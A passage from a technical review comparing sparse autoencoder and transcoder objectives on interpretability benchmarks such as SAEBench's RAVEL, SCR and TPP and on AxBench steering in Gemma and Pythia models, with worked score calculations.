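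Each type has versions with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and with six L0 targets, from 20 to 640. Karvonen and colleagues trained them on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. They trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size.

The dictionaries are closely but not perfectly matched. The types that use a sparsity penalty only roughly hit their L0 targets, so a fair comparison uses whole curves of score against L0. Dictionaries trained on equal data can also need different amounts of computation. Bussmann and colleagues report that a nested dictionary with five cut-offs took about 50% longer to train. The design has 252 combinations of type, width, L0 and model, which leaves little room for repeated runs. Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new method to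 train at several L0 values, because a gain at only one could be noise.

### A smaller RAVEL with trained masks

SAEBench's version of RAVEL covers two of the original five entity types and three attributes of each: cities (country, continent and language) and Nobel laureates (country of birth, field and gender). Karvonen and colleagues keep the 500 entities and 90 templates on which the model is most accurate. They select latents with a trained mask, as Chaudhary and Geiger did, instead of the original's linear probe. They use half of the mask's 7,000 training examples to train it to change the target attribute, and the other half to train it to leave another attribute unchanged. They test the mask on another 3,000 examples.

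These choices affect the scores, and because there are so few attributes, one unwanted change also lowers Isolate more than it does in the original. Scores from different papers are so not comparable, even for the same model. In Mueller and colleagues' version, for example, DAS on Gemma-2-2B scored between 67% and 85% at its best layer, depending on the attribute. In SAEBench, a multi-task DAS trained jointly with a mask scored 0.87.

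That 0.87 is the ceiling for SAEBench's dictionaries, but DAS got 10 passes through the training examples, while the masks over latents got 2. Karvonen and colleagues gave DAS more because it has more parameters. A full rotation of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions has 5.3 million entries, while a mask over the widest dictionary has about 65,000. If two passes are too few to train some masks fully, part of the gap to 0.87 comes from the selection of latents rather than the dictionaries themselves. This would probably lower the widest dictionaries' scores most, since their masks have the most entries.

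### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) tests whether zeroing a few latents can correct a biased classifier. Take a set of short biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. A linear classifier trained on their activations to tell the two professions apart will learn a mixture of profession and gender. On a balanced set, which also has female professors and male nurses, it will often get those people wrong. The test then has three steps:

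1. Train a separate probe to recognise gender, and rank the latents by how much they contribute to its output in either direction.
2. Set the top $k$ latents to zero and add the reconstruction error back.
3. Run the biased classifier on the edited activations of the balanced set, and see how much better it is at telling the professions apart.

The score is

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}},$$

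where $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the edit, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the profession.

Suppose the biased classifier gets 60% of the balanced set right and the directly trained one gets 95%. One dictionary has separate latents for gender, and zeroing them raises the accuracy to 81%, for a score of $0.21/0.35 = 0.6$. In a second dictionary, the "nurse" latent has absorbed "female". Zeroing the gender latents leaves part of the bias, and zeroing the nurse latent as well removes some of the profession. If the accuracy reaches only 67%, the score is 0.2. An edit that changes nothing scores 0, and one that removes more of the profession than of the gender could lower the accuracy to 53%, for a score of −0.2.

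The published score averages over four pairs of professions, where gender is the unwanted signal, and four pairs of Amazon product categories, where review sentiment is. It therefore depends on how a dictionary represents just two concepts, and one unusually clean or messy gender latent could affect half of the pairs.

### Damaging one probe and sparing the others

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) works with any set of classes and needs no correlated labels. It uses one probe per class. For class $i$, the test zeroes the latents that contribute most to recognising that class and measures every probe's accuracy again. Let $A_j$ be the accuracy of probe $j$ before the edit and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy after zeroing the latents for class $i$. Then

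$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \underset{i}{\text{mean}}\,(A_i - A_{i,i}) \;-\; \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}).$$

The first term is the damage to the intended probe, and the second is the damage to the other probes. Karvonen and colleagues reverse the order of subtraction in both terms of their printed formula, which would give good dictionaries negative scores. The form above matches their charts, where higher is better.

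For example, zeroing the latents for "dentist" might lower the dentist probe's accuracy from 95% to 70% and the accuracy of the probes for attorneys, architects and others from 95% to 93%. If every class behaved like this, the score would be $0.25 - 0.02 = 0.23$. An edit scores 0 if it changes nothing or lowers every probe's accuracy equally. The highest possible score is well below 1 because a probe that can no longer detect its class still classifies the other examples correctly. If those make up half of the test set, its accuracy can hardly fall by more than 0.45, from 95% to about 50%.

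For both scores, Karvonen and colleagues zero between 5 and 500 latents and mainly report the results for 20. Both scores measure the edit's effect with linear classifiers, so neither requires running the language model past the dictionary's layer. A high SCR or TPP therefore shows that a dictionary separates information a classifier can read, while only RAVEL measures whether the model's own answers change accordingly.

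A control experiment gives another reason for caution about TPP. Karvonen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on Pythia-1B and on a copy of it with random weights, and the dictionaries for the random model had higher TPP scores. The researchers warn against comparing TPP across models, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. Still, the random model has learned no concepts, though its activations do contain information about which words are in the text. Latents for words such as "dental" may therefore be enough to score well.

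### Rankings by type

On Gemma-2-2B, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, nested dictionaries scored highest on RAVEL, SCR and TPP, and ReLU dictionaries scored lowest on all three. The other five types were often hard to tell apart, as Karvonen and colleagues note in their March 2025 update. The clearest differences were on SCR and on a separate measure of feature absorption, where nested dictionaries led by 30–40%.

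The similar scores of the five middle types fit the argument that their objectives reward the same thing. ReLU's last place is more surprising, because an L1 penalty rewards merging latents less strongly than a penalty on the number of active latents does, and might therefore be expected to produce less absorption. ReLU dictionaries did show less absorption in the first version of the suite, from December 2024. Karvonen and colleagues then improved their training recipe for ReLU dictionaries, keeping the L1 penalty, and the new dictionaries had the most absorption of all. The team attributes the earlier result to latents that never fired. Evidently, training details can reverse a ranking that looks like an effect of the objective.

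Reconstruction quality does not explain the lead of nested dictionaries. At an L0 below 100, the order from best to worst at preserving the model's predictions was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, nested, P-annealing and ReLU. RAVEL leaves out the reconstruction error, so the nested dictionaries' slightly worse reconstruction put them at a disadvantage, but they still came first. ReLU dictionaries reconstruct worst, which could account for part of their low scores. On RAVEL, the model runs directly on the poor reconstruction, and on SCR and TPP, any gender or profession information in the error remains after the zeroing.

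### Where the lead disappears

Above an L0 of 200, nested dictionaries were often no better than the others, probably because there was less absorption for nesting to reduce. Absorption lowers the number of active latents, which is less useful when hundreds can be active. Karvonen and colleagues report less absorption at higher L0 and suspect that strong sparsity forces several concepts into each latent.

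RAVEL and TPP scores rose with L0 and were highest above 400, outside the range where nesting clearly helps. A researcher who cares only about these two scores may be able to raise them by allowing more active latents, without changing the objective, but latents in less sparse dictionaries tend to be harder to interpret. The best SCR scores were mostly at an L0 between 20 and 200, where nesting does help. Karvonen and colleagues find it puzzling that dictionaries score best at different sparsities on SCR and TPP, since the two tests are so similar.

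The lead also shrinks or disappears in narrower dictionaries, and on Pythia-160M nested dictionaries had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small represents professions and demographics too weakly for the test to work well. But *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a different way of training SAEs, reports that its method scored higher on SCR than standard training on this model at every L0 tested, with 65,000 latents. On Gemma-2-2B, it was marginally worse up to an L0 of about 110 and increasingly better above that. SCR can therefore distinguish between dictionaries on Pythia-160M, and the benefit of nesting may really be smaller in small models. Bussmann and colleagues also found no advantage when they tested how well latents recover the board state in a small model trained only on chess.

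### Wider dictionaries

As dictionaries grew from 16,000 to 65,000 latents, the SCR score with a fixed number of zeroed latents fell for most dictionary types and rose for nested ones. Part of the drop could come from keeping that number fixed. Twenty latents are about 1 in 800 of the smaller dictionary and 1 in 3,300 of the larger one, so if a concept splits across more latents in the larger dictionary, zeroing twenty removes less of it.

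Karvonen and colleagues checked this by varying the number of zeroed latents from 5 to 500. Most types without nesting still got worse with width, which suggests absorption or splitting. ReLU dictionaries improved with width, as nested ones did, but from the lowest scores of any type. Only nested dictionaries both improved with width and scored high. In the earlier version of the suite, narrow TopK dictionaries did better on SCR when the test zeroed few latents. When each dictionary could use its best number of zeroed latents, up to 500, Karvonen and colleagues saw no clear advantage for wider ones.

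The public Gemma Scope dictionaries, which use JumpReLU, extend the comparison to a million latents and to the larger Gemma-2-9B. Their SCR and TPP scores also got worse at larger widths. So for most objectives, a narrower dictionary is better for removing a concept by zeroing a few latents. Nesting prevents much of the decline at larger widths, which may be its main practical benefit.

### Which parts of nesting matter

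Bussmann and colleagues found that their nested dictionaries scored clearly higher than the other six types on both SCR and TPP. This is not an independent replication, because the six types came from the SAEBench suite and Karvonen worked on both papers. At an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for a nested dictionary and 0.49 for BatchTopK. The nested dictionary needed one latent for each first letter, compared with three for BatchTopK. However, it reconstructed slightly less of the activations' variance, 70% compared with 72%.

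They also measured how much the decoder directions overlap by training a second, smaller dictionary on the directions themselves. If the "Tokyo" and "Osaka" latents both contain a "Japan" component, the smaller dictionary can rebuild both using a shared direction. For their largest dictionaries, the smaller dictionary explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK's directions and 42% in the nested dictionary's, so nesting reduced the overlap but left much of it.

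Several variants show which features of the objective are responsible. The table compares each with the usual nested dictionary, which has five fixed, equally weighted cut-offs. These dictionaries were trained on 200 million tokens.

| Variant | Absorption | SCR | Preserving the model's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cut-offs | more | lower | better |
| Less weight on the smaller levels | more | lower | better |
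| No feedback from larger levels to smaller ones | less at low L0 | lower | worse |
| Cut-offs drawn at random during training | similar | slightly lower | similar |

BatchTopK is a nested dictionary with a single cut-off at full size. The first two variants fall between BatchTopK and the usual nested dictionary in both design and results, which is good evidence that nesting itself causes the gain in SCR.

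In the variant without feedback, absorption improved at low L0 but SCR fell, so reducing absorption is not enough to raise SCR. In the usual design, the early latents contribute to every reconstruction, including the full one, so the loss at every level shapes them. Blocking the feedback trains them only to reconstruct activations as a small dictionary. That should increase feature hedging, in which a dictionary with too few latents mixes correlated features into them. More hedging would explain the drop in SCR.

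The best weighting of the levels is less certain. Giving the smaller levels less weight lowered SCR here, but a similar change helped in *Feature Hedging* by Chanin and colleagues. The two results are compatible if their weights fall on different sides of the best balance between absorption and hedging.

### Objective, L0 and width on one scale

Karvonen and colleagues plot their scores by type but don't give them in a table. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* gives exact scores on SAEBench's RAVEL test at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, for BatchTopK and nested dictionaries with 16,000 to 524,000 latents. Each score is an average over five random seeds. The table shows how much the Disentangle score changed when only one setting was different.

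| What changed | Held constant | Change in Disentangle |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK to nested | 16,000 latents, L0 400 | +0.002 |
| BatchTopK to nested | 65,000 latents, L0 400 | −0.003 |
| L0 from 200 to 400 | nested, 16,000 latents | +0.013 |
| L0 from 200 to 400 | nested, 524,000 latents | +0.009 |
| L0 from 400 to 800 | BatchTopK, 65,000 latents | +0.005 |
| Width from 16,000 to 65,000 | BatchTopK, L0 400 | +0.011 |
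| Width from 16,000 to 65,000 | nested, L0 400 | +0.006 |
| Width from 16,000 to 524,000 | nested, L0 400 | +0.012 |

The spread between seeds gives these differences a standard error of 0.002 to 0.003. Nesting therefore had no detectable effect at an L0 of 400, while most of the changes in L0 and width had detectable effects. When each type was used at the better of its tested L0 values, BatchTopK was ahead by 0.005 to 0.012 at the three larger widths.

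These results fit SAEBench's finding that nesting's advantage fades above an L0 of 200, but they may also understate the benefit of nesting. The nested dictionaries had cut-offs only at 4,096, 16,384 and the full width, so the narrowest had just two levels, and the variants above suggest that fewer cut-offs help less. Training was also shorter, at 50 million tokens, and the activations were whitened (rescaled to vary equally in all directions). The shorter training is probably the smaller concern, since Karvonen and colleagues found that many scores reach most of their final value by 50 million tokens.

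Depending on width, BatchTopK scored between 0.729 and 0.751 and nested dictionaries between 0.731 and 0.743. If a trivial edit scores 0.5, both types cover 62–68% of the distance from that score to the ceiling of 0.87. The true share is probably lower, because a trivial edit scores higher when entities share the same value for an attribute, and most Nobel laureates, for example, are men. But the Cause scores were around 0.7 and the Isolate scores just under 0.8. An edit that changes everything or nothing could not score this well on both, so these dictionaries separate the attributes to some extent.

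### A larger gain from changing how latents are computed

The same paper introduces BeFOND, a dictionary without an encoder. It computes the latents for each activation over several rounds. In these rounds, latents with overlapping directions suppress each other, so when one accounts for part of the activation, the others account for less of that part. BeFOND also adjusts the decoder's training to learn the directions of rare latents about as fast as those of common ones.

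Its Disentangle score was 0.786 with 16,000 latents and 0.827 with 524,000. BatchTopK scored 0.748 at the larger width, and the gap of 0.079 is several times any effect in the table above. Both components of the score were higher than BatchTopK's, with Cause at 0.800 against 0.719 and Isolate at 0.854 against 0.776. A Gemma Scope dictionary of the same width, trained on 160 times as many tokens, scored 0.756.

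The gain is unlikely to come mainly from BeFOND's different objective, which treats each latent as on or off with some probability and balances reconstruction against how surprising the pattern of latents is. The paper also tested a method that computes its latents in rounds under a probabilistic objective but trains its decoder with Adam, a standard optimiser. With 524,000 latents, this method scored 0.685, well below BatchTopK. Running BeFOND for more rounds also generally raised its RAVEL score, even though the trained directions stayed the same. So how a method computes latents and updates its decoder can matter more for attribute swaps than whether it is nested. The rounds do mean that BeFOND takes more compute to run.

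### Penalties on similar latents

Nesting is one way to discourage absorption. Another is to penalise pairs of latents that look as though they share a concept. OrtSAE penalises decoder directions that point the same way, however often or strongly the latents fire. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, also take the latents' values into account:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{C2R}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\right).$$

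Here $n$ is the number of latents, $Z_i$ lists the values of latent $i$ on every token in a batch, and $j(i)$ is the latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$. The factor $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions, or zero if that similarity is negative.

In the Asia and Japan example, suppose a batch has four tokens about other Asian countries and one about Japan. With separate latents, the directions are perpendicular, so $\rho_i = 0$ and there is no penalty. After absorption, the Asia latent fires with value 1 on four tokens, which gives $\|Z\|_2 = 2$, and the merged Japan latent fires once with value 1.41. The cosine similarity between their directions is 0.71, so the penalty is $0.5 \times (2 + 1.41) \approx 1.71$. Absorption still reduces the number of active latents, but it now increases the penalty.

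Jin and colleagues added this penalty to BatchTopK dictionaries with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They trained TopK, BatchTopK, nested and OrtSAE dictionaries on the same 500 million tokens, with L0 values from 60 to 120. On both SCR and TPP, the penalized dictionaries beat TopK, BatchTopK and OrtSAE and scored about as well as nested ones. Nested dictionaries had the least absorption, but they were the only type that made the model's predictions noticeably worse.

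This result, from a different group using different training text, is the best independent support for the SAEBench ranking on SCR and TPP. It also shows that objectives other than nesting can produce the gain. The objectives that do so all discourage latents from sharing a concept. However, SCR and TPP cover few concepts, and Chanin has since questioned the reliability of both tests.

On RAVEL, however, dictionaries trained with the new penalty scored about the same as plain BatchTopK. These dictionaries had an L0 in the range where SAEBench found nesting to help, so the lack of a gain is informative. One possible reason is that the absorption measure covers only first letters, and a dictionary can improve on those without representing countries and continents any better. Another is that a trained mask can make up for some absorption by copying more latents, whereas SCR and TPP zero a fixed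 number.

Zeroing a fixed number of latents can also penalise dictionaries that have several latents for the same concept. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combined SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights, and the combination did poorly on both SCR and TPP. A combined dictionary probably contains several versions of a "female" latent, so zeroing 20 latents removes fewer distinct parts of the concept. The component SAEs were trained with the same objective as a single SAE, so a low score on these tests need not mean that the objective failed to separate the concepts.

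## Transcoders: what has been measured and what has not

No one appears to have published a RAVEL, SCR, TPP or AxBench score for any kind of transcoder. One reason is that swapping a transcoder's latents changes only what one MLP adds to the residual stream.

### Where a swap between Paris and Tokyo acts

Suppose that after layer 10, the stream on "Paris" holds 4 units of a direction $f$ for "France", one from the embedding and one from each of the MLPs at layers 8, 9 and 10. The stream on "Tokyo" holds 4 units of a direction $j$ for "Japan", from the same sources. The model outputs whichever country has more units. The table shows the stream on "Paris" after a swap, using dictionaries that make no errors.

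| What the swap copies from Tokyo | Stream on Paris | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, residual stream after layer 10 | $4j$ | Japan |
| Transcoder latents, layer 10 | $3f + j$ | France |
| SAE latents, MLP output at layer 10 | $3f + j$ | France |
| Transcoder latents, layers 8, 9 and 10 | $f + 3j$ | Japan |

Although the layer-10 transcoder is perfect, intervening on it does not change the country the model gives for Paris, so Cause is 0. Isolate is 1 because the model still gives French as the language. Neither score measures whether the transcoder has separate latents for countries and languages.

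RAVEL would also need a different editing step. Karvonen and colleagues decode the edited latents and replace the residual stream with the result. A transcoder decodes only to the MLP's output, so the same step would delete the $3f$ and everything else earlier layers wrote. The decoded vector would have to replace the MLP's output instead.

A fair comparison of the objectives would pair the transcoder with an SAE on the output of the same MLP, so that both edit the same vector. Copying the whole MLP output first would help find the layers where that change affects the model's answer. At other layers, both dictionaries would score about 0.5 whatever their latents represent.

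Comparing transcoders with a residual-stream SAE requires swapping transcoder latents at several layers at once. This would show which method edits the model better, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because the transcoders would act on several layers and still miss what the embedding and attention layers write to the residual stream.

Paulo and colleagues point out that adding the identity matrix $I$ to a skip transcoder's shortcut turns it into a "residual stream transcoder", which predicts the whole stream after the MLP:

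$$\hat{x}_{\text{after}} = W_2\,z + (W_{\text{skip}} + I)\,x + b_2.$$

This does not solve the problem for swaps, because replacing the latents $z$ with $z'$ still changes the result by only $W_2(z' - z)$, while the $3f$ passes through the identity matrix unchanged.

SCR and TPP raise the same difficulty. Even if a researcher zeroed every gender latent in a transcoder, a probe on the residual stream could still detect gender from the outputs of earlier layers. Training the probes on the MLP's output instead would fix this. Steering doesn't need this change, because a researcher can add a transcoder's decoder direction to the stream just like an SAE's, so testing transcoders on AxBench seems technically feasible.

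### Interpretability on the same MLP layers

Paulo and colleagues did use the fair pairing, though not to test editing. They trained SAEs, transcoders and skip transcoders to produce the same MLP outputs in Pythia-160M, and did the same with SAEs and skip transcoders in Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B. They used TopK for every dictionary and trained each one on 8 billion tokens.

Llama 3.1 70B, a larger language model, wrote a description of each latent from 40 passages and then used that description to judge new passages. The detection score is its accuracy at telling which passages activate the latent. The fuzzing score is its accuracy at telling whether highlighted tokens are the ones that activated the latent. Random guessing would give about 50% on either. The table shows both scores for dictionaries with 32 active latents, and how much the studied model's prediction loss rose when each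 dictionary's output replaced the MLP's.

| Model | Dictionary | Detection (%) | Fuzzing (%) | Rise in loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | SAE | 70.2 | 74.6 | 1.10 |
| Pythia-160M | Transcoder | 78.7 | 85.4 | 1.23 |
| Pythia-160M | Skip transcoder | 80.9 | 86.4 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | SAE | 71.7 | 77.2 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Skip transcoder | 79.4 | 85.7 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAE | 75.8 | 80.5 | 1.60 |
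| Gemma 2 2B | Skip transcoder | 79.6 | 84.6 | 0.53 |

Transcoder latents were easier to describe in every comparison, but only the skip version also did less damage to the model's predictions. The loss figures are somewhat noisy. The plain transcoder's figure rose to 1.46% with 64 active latents instead of 32, although more latents should have lowered it.

The Gemma SAEs were also a weak baseline. At the four layers tested with SAEBench, they explained only 17–22% of the variance in the MLP's output, compared with 67–82% for the skip transcoders. Part of that gap must come from the transcoders' skip connection, which has no sparsity limit.

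Paulo and colleagues ran the SAEBench tests for reconstruction, sparse probing (how well a classifier can recognise a concept from only a few latents) and feature absorption. Skip transcoders did better than SAEs on sparse probing at five of six layers in Pythia-160M and four of seven in Llama, but worse at all three Gemma layers where both were scored. They showed less absorption at only 7 of 18 layers, with error ranges often near 20 points. These results give no reason to expect transcoders to separate attributes better. The interpretability scores also can't replace swap or steering tests, because recognising a concept is different from producing it.

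### Recovering the directions that an MLP writes

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a small language model in which the correct directions are known. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only 8 can be active on a token, so its output is the sum of 8 known vectors. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the output of the middle layer, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active.

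The average cosine similarity between each true vector and its most similar decoder direction was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. The transcoder also scored higher when both dictionaries used BatchTopK or nesting, and when both had 4 or 16 active latents.

This is the clearest evidence that the change of objective can improve the directions themselves, but the test favours the transcoder. The transcoder has almost the same form as this unusual MLP, so it could in principle copy the MLP exactly, while the SAE receives only the sum of 8 vectors and has to infer which ones they were. An ordinary MLP isn't limited to 8 active neurons, so a transcoder can only approximate it. Also, each true vector is what a single neuron adds to the output, which need not correspond to an attribute such as a city's country.

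### Steering sentiment at matched strength

In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) compared steering directly, though not on AxBench. They averaged each latent's value over positive sentences, subtracted its average over negative ones, and added the resulting vector to the latents at every layer. They set the steering strength for each type of dictionary to produce the same change in next-token probabilities, a KL divergence of 0.05 per token.

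The table shows how far steering moved a sentiment classifier's probability that the generated text was positive, averaged over both directions and five training seeds. It includes cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

| Model | SAE | Transcoder | TopK SAE | Cross-layer transcoder | End-to-end SAE |
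|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.124 | 0.131 | 0.138 | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.139 | 0.148 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.171 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.146 | 0.155 | 0.162 | 0.170 | 0.174 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.115 | 0.122 | 0.129 | 0.137 | 0.158 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.146 | 0.160 | 0.166 | 0.174 | 0.178 |

In all five models, the transcoder scores 0.007 to 0.014 above the plain SAE and 0.006 to 0.008 below the TopK SAE. Whether this favours transcoders depends on which SAE is the right control. That is the plain SAE if the transcoder uses a ReLU and an L1 penalty, as in the original design, and the TopK SAE if it uses TopK. The sparsity mechanism matters about as much here as the prediction target. On GPT-2 large, a JumpReLU SAE scored 0.155, the same as the transcoder.

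The transcoder in this experiment also seems to predict the whole residual stream after a layer, not just the MLP's output. If so, its latents can control the whole stream, but it is a different kind of dictionary from the one Dunefsky and colleagues introduced. Transcoders also beat plain SAEs at raising accuracy on a set of truthfulness questions, but on GPT-2 small the lead is about five of the 163 test questions.

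The end-to-end SAEs' lead is larger and more consistent. This is consistent with the earlier finding that their directions have weak effects per unit of length, because Kaneko and colleagues matched steering strengths by effect on the output. However, the model ran on decoded latents at every layer during steering, which probably suits dictionaries trained to preserve the output. Kaneko and colleagues' own objective, which trains each layer's latents to predict the next layer's, did best in 15 of 16 model-task combinations.

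### Swapping entities across many layers

Birardi and Paulo (2025) came closest to measuring a Cause score in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*. They used a public cross-layer transcoder with about 2.5 million latents across the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B. For prompts such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they sorted the latents into groups that respond to the city, the state and the capital. They then suppressed these groups and amplified the matching groups from a prompt about another state.

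After the edits, the model's continuation contained the start of the new capital's name for 72.8% of 2,450 pairs of states. The rate was 0.7% when random latents, matched for number and layer, were edited instead, and 4.2% with latents chosen for their overall influence on the output. The original edits also worked for 77.8% of pairs when the answer was a book's author, but for only 41.7% with company founders and 18.9% with painters' first names.

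These success rates are not comparable with RAVEL's Cause score. RAVEL copies latents without amplifying them, whereas Birardi and Paulo searched for an amplification that worked and counted the best of seven combinations of groups for each pair. Successful amplifications clustered around 2.4 and 6.9 times the original value. Amplification would also help in the example above, where the layer-10 transcoder would change the answer if the researcher added $4j$ instead of $j$.

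Some of the latents also promote a particular word, such as "Austin", late in the network. Amplifying them can change the answer without changing the model's representation of where Dallas is. Unlike Isolate, the success rate does not measure whether other facts about the city survived the edit. In three of the four domains, random latents suppressed the old answer even more than the chosen ones did, which shows that an edit can easily disrupt a fact without replacing it.

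### Gemma Scope 2

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) already provides the dictionaries for a better comparison. It includes SAEs and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. SAEs on MLP outputs, transcoders with a shortcut and transcoders without one are all available at the same widths and target L0 values. At four layers of each model, dictionaries for one setting were trained with several random seeds, so a researcher could check whether a difference exceeds the variation between seeds.

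McDougall and colleagues measured reconstruction, damage to predictions, how often latents fire, and how well a language model can describe them. They also compared the sizes of the graphs that different transcoders produce. They report no RAVEL, SCR, TPP or steering scores.

Chanin notes that SAEBench's RAVEL entities and prompts are specific to Gemma-2-2B, so running RAVEL on these models would take some preparation. The first Gemma Scope collection avoids this problem because it has both transcoders and MLP-output SAEs for Gemma-2-2B.

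### Tracing computation between layers

Researchers designed transcoders to trace how latents in one layer affect those in later layers, not to swap attributes. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder and hold the attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Each latent's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier latents, the prompt's tokens and reconstruction errors, and they draw these contributions as a graph. Google DeepMind (2025) likewise presents the skip and cross-layer transcoders in Gemma Scope 2 as tools for deciphering multi-step computations.

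Researchers judge transcoders for tracing partly by a replacement score, the share of influence from the prompt to the output that runs through latents rather than reconstruction errors. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues (*The Circuits Research Landscape*, 2025) found that cross-layer transcoders generally beat single-layer ones on GPT-2 small, even with the same number of parameters. Adding a shortcut improved reconstruction but mostly lowered the replacement score. End-to-end fine-tuning made the model's predictions more accurate but did not raise the replacement score. Changing the objective can thus improve a transcoder's outputs without making it more useful for tracing.

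A low Cause score at one layer is not a failure for a tool with this purpose, since one MLP's contribution may be too small to change the answer. The Isolate score matters more, because if one latent wrote both a city's country and its language, the graph would link the country to every later step that uses the language.

Interventions are also needed to check the graphs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows in a toy model that sparsity penalties can reward replacing a chain of steps with direct links that give the same output. Suppose the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, but the transcoder has a latent that goes straight from Dallas to Austin. The transcoder's output would be correct, but its graph would omit the Texas step. If replacing "Texas" with "California" inside the model changed the answer to Sacramento, that would reveal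 the error, because the graph shows no path through the state. Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with such edits and find that the effects mostly match, but not always. A suitable benchmark for transcoders would score this agreement, including whether latents stay unchanged when the graph does not connect them to the edited one.

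## Steering generated text: dictionaries against simple baselines

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to measure how well steering can add a chosen concept to a model's text while the text still answers the user's request. It covers hundreds of concepts and compares dictionaries with prompting, fine-tuning and directions learned from labels. The dictionaries scored far below most of these alternatives. But the dictionaries all had the same training objective, so evidence about the effect of objectives has to come from later studies that reuse AxBench's scoring.

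### How AxBench scores a response

The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website that lists the latents of public dictionaries with a short description of each. Language models wrote the descriptions from text examples on which each latent fires. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. Many concepts are narrow, such as errors and warnings about file access.

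The methods that need labels train on 144 examples per concept. In half of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered an instruction and worked the concept into its answer. The other half are ordinary answers from the Gemma model the researchers wanted to steer. Generating the examples for one concept cost less than a cent.

For each concept, the test uses 10 instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of user requests, chosen without regard to the concept. The model answers each instruction at 14 steering strengths, in up to 128 tokens. The answers to five of the instructions determine the best strength for that concept and method, and the answers to the other five count towards the score.

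GPT-4o-mini then grades each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it includes the concept ($C$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$S = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F},$$

or 0 if any of the three grades is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples of this scoring. With an "alcohol" latent turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score is $3/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5$. With a "China" latent turned up, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. It got 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so the harmonic mean is 0, although an ordinary average would be 1.

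The lowest score above zero is 1, which an answer gets when all three of its grades are 1. A method that averages 0.165 therefore scored above zero on at most 16.5% of its answers.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering directions

The table gives the average scores for the main methods. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt telling the model to include the concept. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, trains a small addition to the model's weights, and LoReFT trains a small edit to its activations. Rank-1 representation finetuning (ReFT-r1) learns one direction per concept.

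| Method | Average | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
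| SAE, latent chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, latent re-picked with labelled data | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 |

Difference of means beats the SAE by 0.12 to 0.13 at the earlier layer of each model, but by only 0.02 to 0.03 at the later one. Wu and colleagues also compared the two methods concept by concept, and difference of means had a win rate of 58.7%, counting a tie as half a win.

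The training data may also have lowered this baseline's score. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the two sets differ in author as well as in concept. They can also differ in genre. For a programming concept, the positive examples are full of code, while the negative ones are mostly ordinary text. A difference-of-means direction includes all of these differences, so its lead over the SAE might be larger with better-matched examples.

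### How ReFT-r1 learns a direction

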